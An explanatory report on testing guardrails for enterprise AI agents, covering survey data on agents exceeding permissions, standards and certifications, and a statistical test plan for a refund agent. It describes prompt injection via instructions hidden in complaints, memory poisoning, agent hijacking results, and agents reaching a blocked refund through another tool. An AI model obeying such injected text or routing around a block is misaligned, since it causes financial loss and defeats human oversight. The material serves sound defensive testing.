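The wording of the 53% figure appears in Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their permissions, which leaves 39% who gave some other answer, perhaps a higher frequency or "don't know". Zenity's chief executive counted everyone except the 8% when he called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". Zenity sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The phrase "exceed intended permissions" could mean either that an agent got around an access control or that it used a right the company had granted by mistake.

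Such figures can differ widely between surveys, even when the same non-profit runs them. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% reported agent-related incidents over the same length of time. That survey had a different sponsor, Token Security, and questioned 418 people in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap is more likely due to differences in the questions or in who chose to answer than to a sudden rise in incidents over a few months.

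EY's 85% could include firms with excellent guardrails, because a policy engine that refuses a refund also works without real-time human involvement. The figure is therefore not the share of firms with uncontrolled agents. It is also separate from the 85% of technology leaders who said, in EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), that they put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI.

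IBM's 77% figure covers AI in general, and "governance capabilities" could mean anything from slow paperwork to a missing guardrail. The same release reports that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents and deploy 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance. If both comparisons use the same groups, organisations with built-in control have about 95% fewer incidents per agent. Better control might explain part of that difference, but so might simpler agents or a different way of counting incidents.

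### What managers can't report

Managers can report only the incidents they know about. Suppose agents at two companies each pay ten wrong refunds. One company compares its refunds with its orders every week and finds eight of the errors, while the other never checks. In a survey, the company that checks would report incidents and the other would report none.

A working guardrail can make a company look worse if the actions it blocks are counted as incidents. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 99% of 1,754 senior leaders reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year. That count includes wrong actions that a control blocked before they had any effect, and the survey did not measure severity. In the same survey, 6% of organisations said they could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all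 of their agents. Among organisations that reported a wrong action, 77% of this group had stopped every one in time, compared with 62% of the others. These figures are self-reported, and EY warns that its grouping does not assess whether controls are effective.

Surveys suggest that an organisation's confidence in its guardrails is weak evidence that they work. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports on research by the security company Cequence and a firm of analysts. Only a third of agents had the narrowest access they needed, yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), by contrast, 74% agreed that agents often receive too much access, perhaps because respondents judge agents in general more harshly than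 their own. In a survey by the governance vendor OneTrust, described in Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026), about three-quarters of respondents were confident in their governance, yet nearly half reported unapproved actions by AI systems.

Questions about what a company has done are more useful. In a Grant Thornton survey, only one organisation in five had tested a response plan for AI failures (CPA Practice Advisor, *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds*). An IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East found that 13% apply independent assurance to AI from outside suppliers (IT-Online, *AI agents are testing corporate governance*, 2026). Neely reports that 98% of the firms in EY's September survey had a formal AI policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own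 systems. Among firms that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. The survey can't show whether the reviews found the most serious problems.

### Having a control and showing that it works

Standards and official guidance differ in how much proof they require. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, lists ten risks and suggests measures against each. The risks include attackers hijacking the agent's goal, misusing its tools, abusing its identity and privileges, and poisoning its memory. A company can use the list to choose test cases. To test a refund agent, for example, it might hide an instruction in a complaint to try to hijack the agent's goal, or plant a false note in the agent's memory saying that a customer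 is always entitled to refunds. But OWASP sets no pass mark and issues no certificate, so a company can say it "follows" the list without having tested its guardrails.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls is stricter. It has a separate control for assessment, which requires an organisation to determine whether its other controls are in place correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. For a refund limit, that means confirming that the limit is set at $200 and not $2,000, that the gateway refuses a larger refund, and that no customer receives one by another route. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for most companies. NIST has only proposed its versions for agents, and in a 2026 request for information it asked companies and researchers how to assess the security of agents. A company therefore can't yet claim to have passed a NIST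 test for agent guardrails.

In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), national cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly recommend that outside experts audit and attack a system before it goes live, and that the company run a full evaluation before switching to a new version of the model. The advice is voluntary, and because it covers AI systems in general, it doesn't specify how to test a tool call.

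AIUC-1 is a voluntary certification for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. Its requirements include controls that prevent unauthorised tool calls and outside testing of the agent's tool calls at least every three months. Buyers should look for both, but the certificate covers the product as the testers set it up. A buyer who adds a payment tool or a new refund rule has a different system from the one tested. Buyers should ask the vendor how many harmful calls the testers tried, how many got through, and whether the testers knew how the guardrail worked.

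Buyers may learn less about agents from more familiar certificates than they assume. In the Zenity-funded survey, 34% of respondents named SOC 2 or ISO 27001 among the frameworks that most influence how they govern agents. For a SOC 2 Type 1 report, an auditor examines the design of a company's controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period of months. But if the company describes its control as "a manager reviews agents' permissions every quarter", the auditor can confirm that the reviews took place without anyone testing whether an agent could issue a forbidden refund.

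Some legal duties apply even to companies that only use agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing how well their security measures work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires the financial companies it covers to regularly test or monitor their key safeguards. Neither sets a maximum miss rate. The EU's AI Act will require companies to monitor the high-risk systems they use and keep those systems' logs, but the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring and would not normally include a refund agent.

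### Seven checks, from a single rule to live work

The easiest check is a test for each rule. A tester writes a request and the correct answer, and software checks that the policy engine gives that answer. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, includes a test runner that can also report which lines of policy code the tests did not run. The correct answers should come from the company's refund policy, not from the code. If the code has the wrong refund limit and the tester copies it into the test, the test will pass despite the error.

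Next, the company can replay recorded work through the guardrail. Anthropic did this with its employees' tool calls, and Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real work so that the replay also included harmful actions. Replay is good at finding actions that the guardrail wrongly blocks, because most recorded actions are acceptable. It can't show what the agent would have done after a block, for the reason Ray proved. The company therefore also needs closed-loop tests with a live agent and a copy of its tools.

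In a log-only trial, the guardrail receives live calls and records its decisions but stops nothing. AWS offers such a mode for AgentCore's policy engine, and Sysdig's policies start by sending alerts only. A trial exposes problems that the test data may not contain, such as a missing field, a new type of refund or a judge that responds too slowly at busy times. It also lets the company test coverage by comparing the payment service's list of refunds with the guardrail's log. Any refund without a matching decision took a route that the guardrail doesn't check.

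Organisations run attack exercises before they trust a guardrail with real money. Trajectory Labs withheld its scenarios from Anthropic, and Apollo held back some of its attacks for a second round. A company can copy both practices by showing its developers only some of the successful attacks and using the rest to test the repair. Otherwise, the developers may block only the exact wording they were shown and leave the weakness in place.

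Once blocking is on, the company should regularly attempt an action that the guardrail must deny, as in guardscope's readiness test or Palo Alto Networks' harmless prompt. For example, it could attempt a refund on a dummy account, so that nobody loses money if the guardrail has stopped working and the refund goes through.

Misses are harder to find, because a miss looks like any other allowed action. Random sampling is simple but of limited help. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong, and the guardrail stops 50 of the wrong ones and allows the rest. Its miss rate is 50%, but only 0.5% of the allowed refunds are wrong. A random sample of 299 allowed refunds has about a 22% chance of containing no wrong ones. If that happened, the reviewers would have shown that few allowed refunds are wrong, but they still wouldn't know what share of wrong refunds the guardrail stops.

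Reviewers should therefore add a sample of risky cases, such as refunds close to the limit, several refunds to one customer, or calls the agent made just after a block. They can also draw cases from customer complaints and corrections in the accounts, which don't depend on the guardrail's judgment. Anthropic examined sessions that separate safety software had flagged, which is an efficient way to find harm. But a targeted sample can't be used to estimate the overall rate of harm, so the company still needs the random sample.

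The last check is to repeat the others after any change to the model, the tools or the policy. Even an edit that looks like a tighter restriction can allow more, as AWS showed with its discount rule. Suppliers can also change a model without the customer doing anything. A company can guard against this by staying on a fixed version of the model, where the supplier allows it, and repeating the tests on a schedule, such as the three-month interval in AIUC-1.

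### A test plan for the refund agent

Suppose Priya's company enforces its refund limits ($200 each, $500 a day) with a policy engine and uses a model judge to assess whether the customer's complaint justifies a refund. Before the company runs any tests, it writes down the cases and pass marks:

| Check | Cases | Pass mark | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Refunds of $199, $200 and $201; a negative amount; a user with no role; three refunds of $190, one after another, all at once and in separate sessions | Every decision matches the written policy | Requests, expected answers and actual answers |
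| Replay | 2,000 past refunds that staff have confirmed as correct | At most 12 wrong blocks | Labels, and who assigned them |
| Log-only trial | All refunds for two weeks | A logged decision for every refund in the payment records | Both lists and every mismatch |
| Harmful calls | 299 different wrong refunds or equivalent losses | No payment goes through | Full input to the guardrail, its decision and the payment record |
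| Attack exercise | Five days of attempts by testers who know the rules | No money reaches the testers | Every attempt, including failures |
| Daily denial | A $201 refund on a dummy account | Refused and logged, with no payment | Time, decision and payment record |
| Monthly sample | 300 random allowed refunds and 100 risky ones | Staff investigate every wrong refund and add its type to the tests | Reviewers' decisions and reasons |

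The rule tests don't need hundreds of repetitions, because a policy engine gives the same answer each time. They can still find serious errors. For example, the test with separate sessions will fail if the daily total relies on AgentCore's session history.

The 299 harmful calls test the parts of the system whose answers can vary. If those parts missed 1% of harmful calls, the chance of no misses in 299 independent tests would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If there are no misses, the organisation can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, as long as future harmful calls resemble the tested ones.

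The company could divide the calls like this:

- 60 refunds on another customer's order
- 60 refunds for goods the customer never bought or has already had refunded
- 60 refunds for complaints that don't justify one
- 60 refunds prompted by instructions hidden in a complaint or attachment
- 59 losses through another tool, such as store credit or a gift card

The tests have to cover different situations, because if the company rewords 30 situations about ten times each, the upper bound could be as high as 9.5%. The claim also applies only to this mixture of cases. If the guardrail missed none of 60 hidden instructions, the upper bound for that type would still be about 5%. To claim a miss rate below 1% for each of the five types, the company would need 299 tests of each, or 1,495 in all.

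Each harmful call also has to reach the guardrail. If testers ask a live agent to make the 299 wrong refunds and it refuses 200 of them, only 99 calls test the guardrail, and the upper bound rises to about 3%. Software should therefore submit the 299 calls directly to the guardrail, together with the conversations that led to them. A separate closed-loop test with the live agent can show whether the agent finds another way to pay the refund after a block.

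A pass mark of zero is hard even on a good guardrail. The company can allow up to two misses if it runs 628 tests, which supports the same claim:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing with no misses in 299 | Chance of passing with at most two in 628 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

The company has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If it starts with 299 tests, finds a miss and only then extends the test to 628, a weak guardrail gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%. If the company repairs the guardrail after a miss, it needs new cases for the next attempt, because the developers could have fixed only the old ones.

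The replay prevents the company from passing by blocking everything. If the guardrail's true rate of wrongly blocking acceptable refunds were 1%, the chance of 12 or fewer wrong blocks in 2,000 would be about 4%, so a pass is evidence that the rate is below 1%. For every check, the company should also record the versions of the model, its instructions, the tools, the policy and the guardrail. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a result still applies.

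### How checks mislead

A dashboard that counts blocks as successes can make a worse guardrail look better. The count rises when the guardrail blocks more acceptable actions, or when one agent keeps repeating the same forbidden call. LeanGuard would have scored higher on this count if it had refused actions without explaining why, although its explanations helped agents complete more of the blocked actions properly. A block also doesn't prove that the company avoided the loss, because the agent may reach the same result through another tool, so the payment record is better evidence.

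Tests that use only known attacks can badly underestimate the risk from new ones. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's environments. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Experts then developed new attacks against that model, and the strongest of these succeeded against the same agent 81% of the time. For this reason, the refund plan reports the attack exercise as a number of days and attempts, and doesn't convert it into a miss rate.

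An auditor can also read a sound policy without discovering that nothing enforces it. The companies whose confidential emails reached Copilot had the right DLP policies, and an audit of those settings would have found no fault. Asking Copilot to summarise a test email labelled confidential in the Drafts folder would have exposed the error. People can also bypass a policy. In EY's September survey, as Neely summarises it, 47% of respondents acknowledged that their firm had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. An auditor can check for this by picking agents already in use, asking for their pre-launch test results, and trying one forbidden action on each.

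Human approval needs the same kind of test. A log may show that a manager approved every refund above a limit, as the policy requires, but the managers could be approving requests out of habit. Most of Anthropic's paid testers did this with dangerous commands. The company can occasionally add an obviously wrong refund on a dummy account to the managers' queue and record how many managers refuse it.
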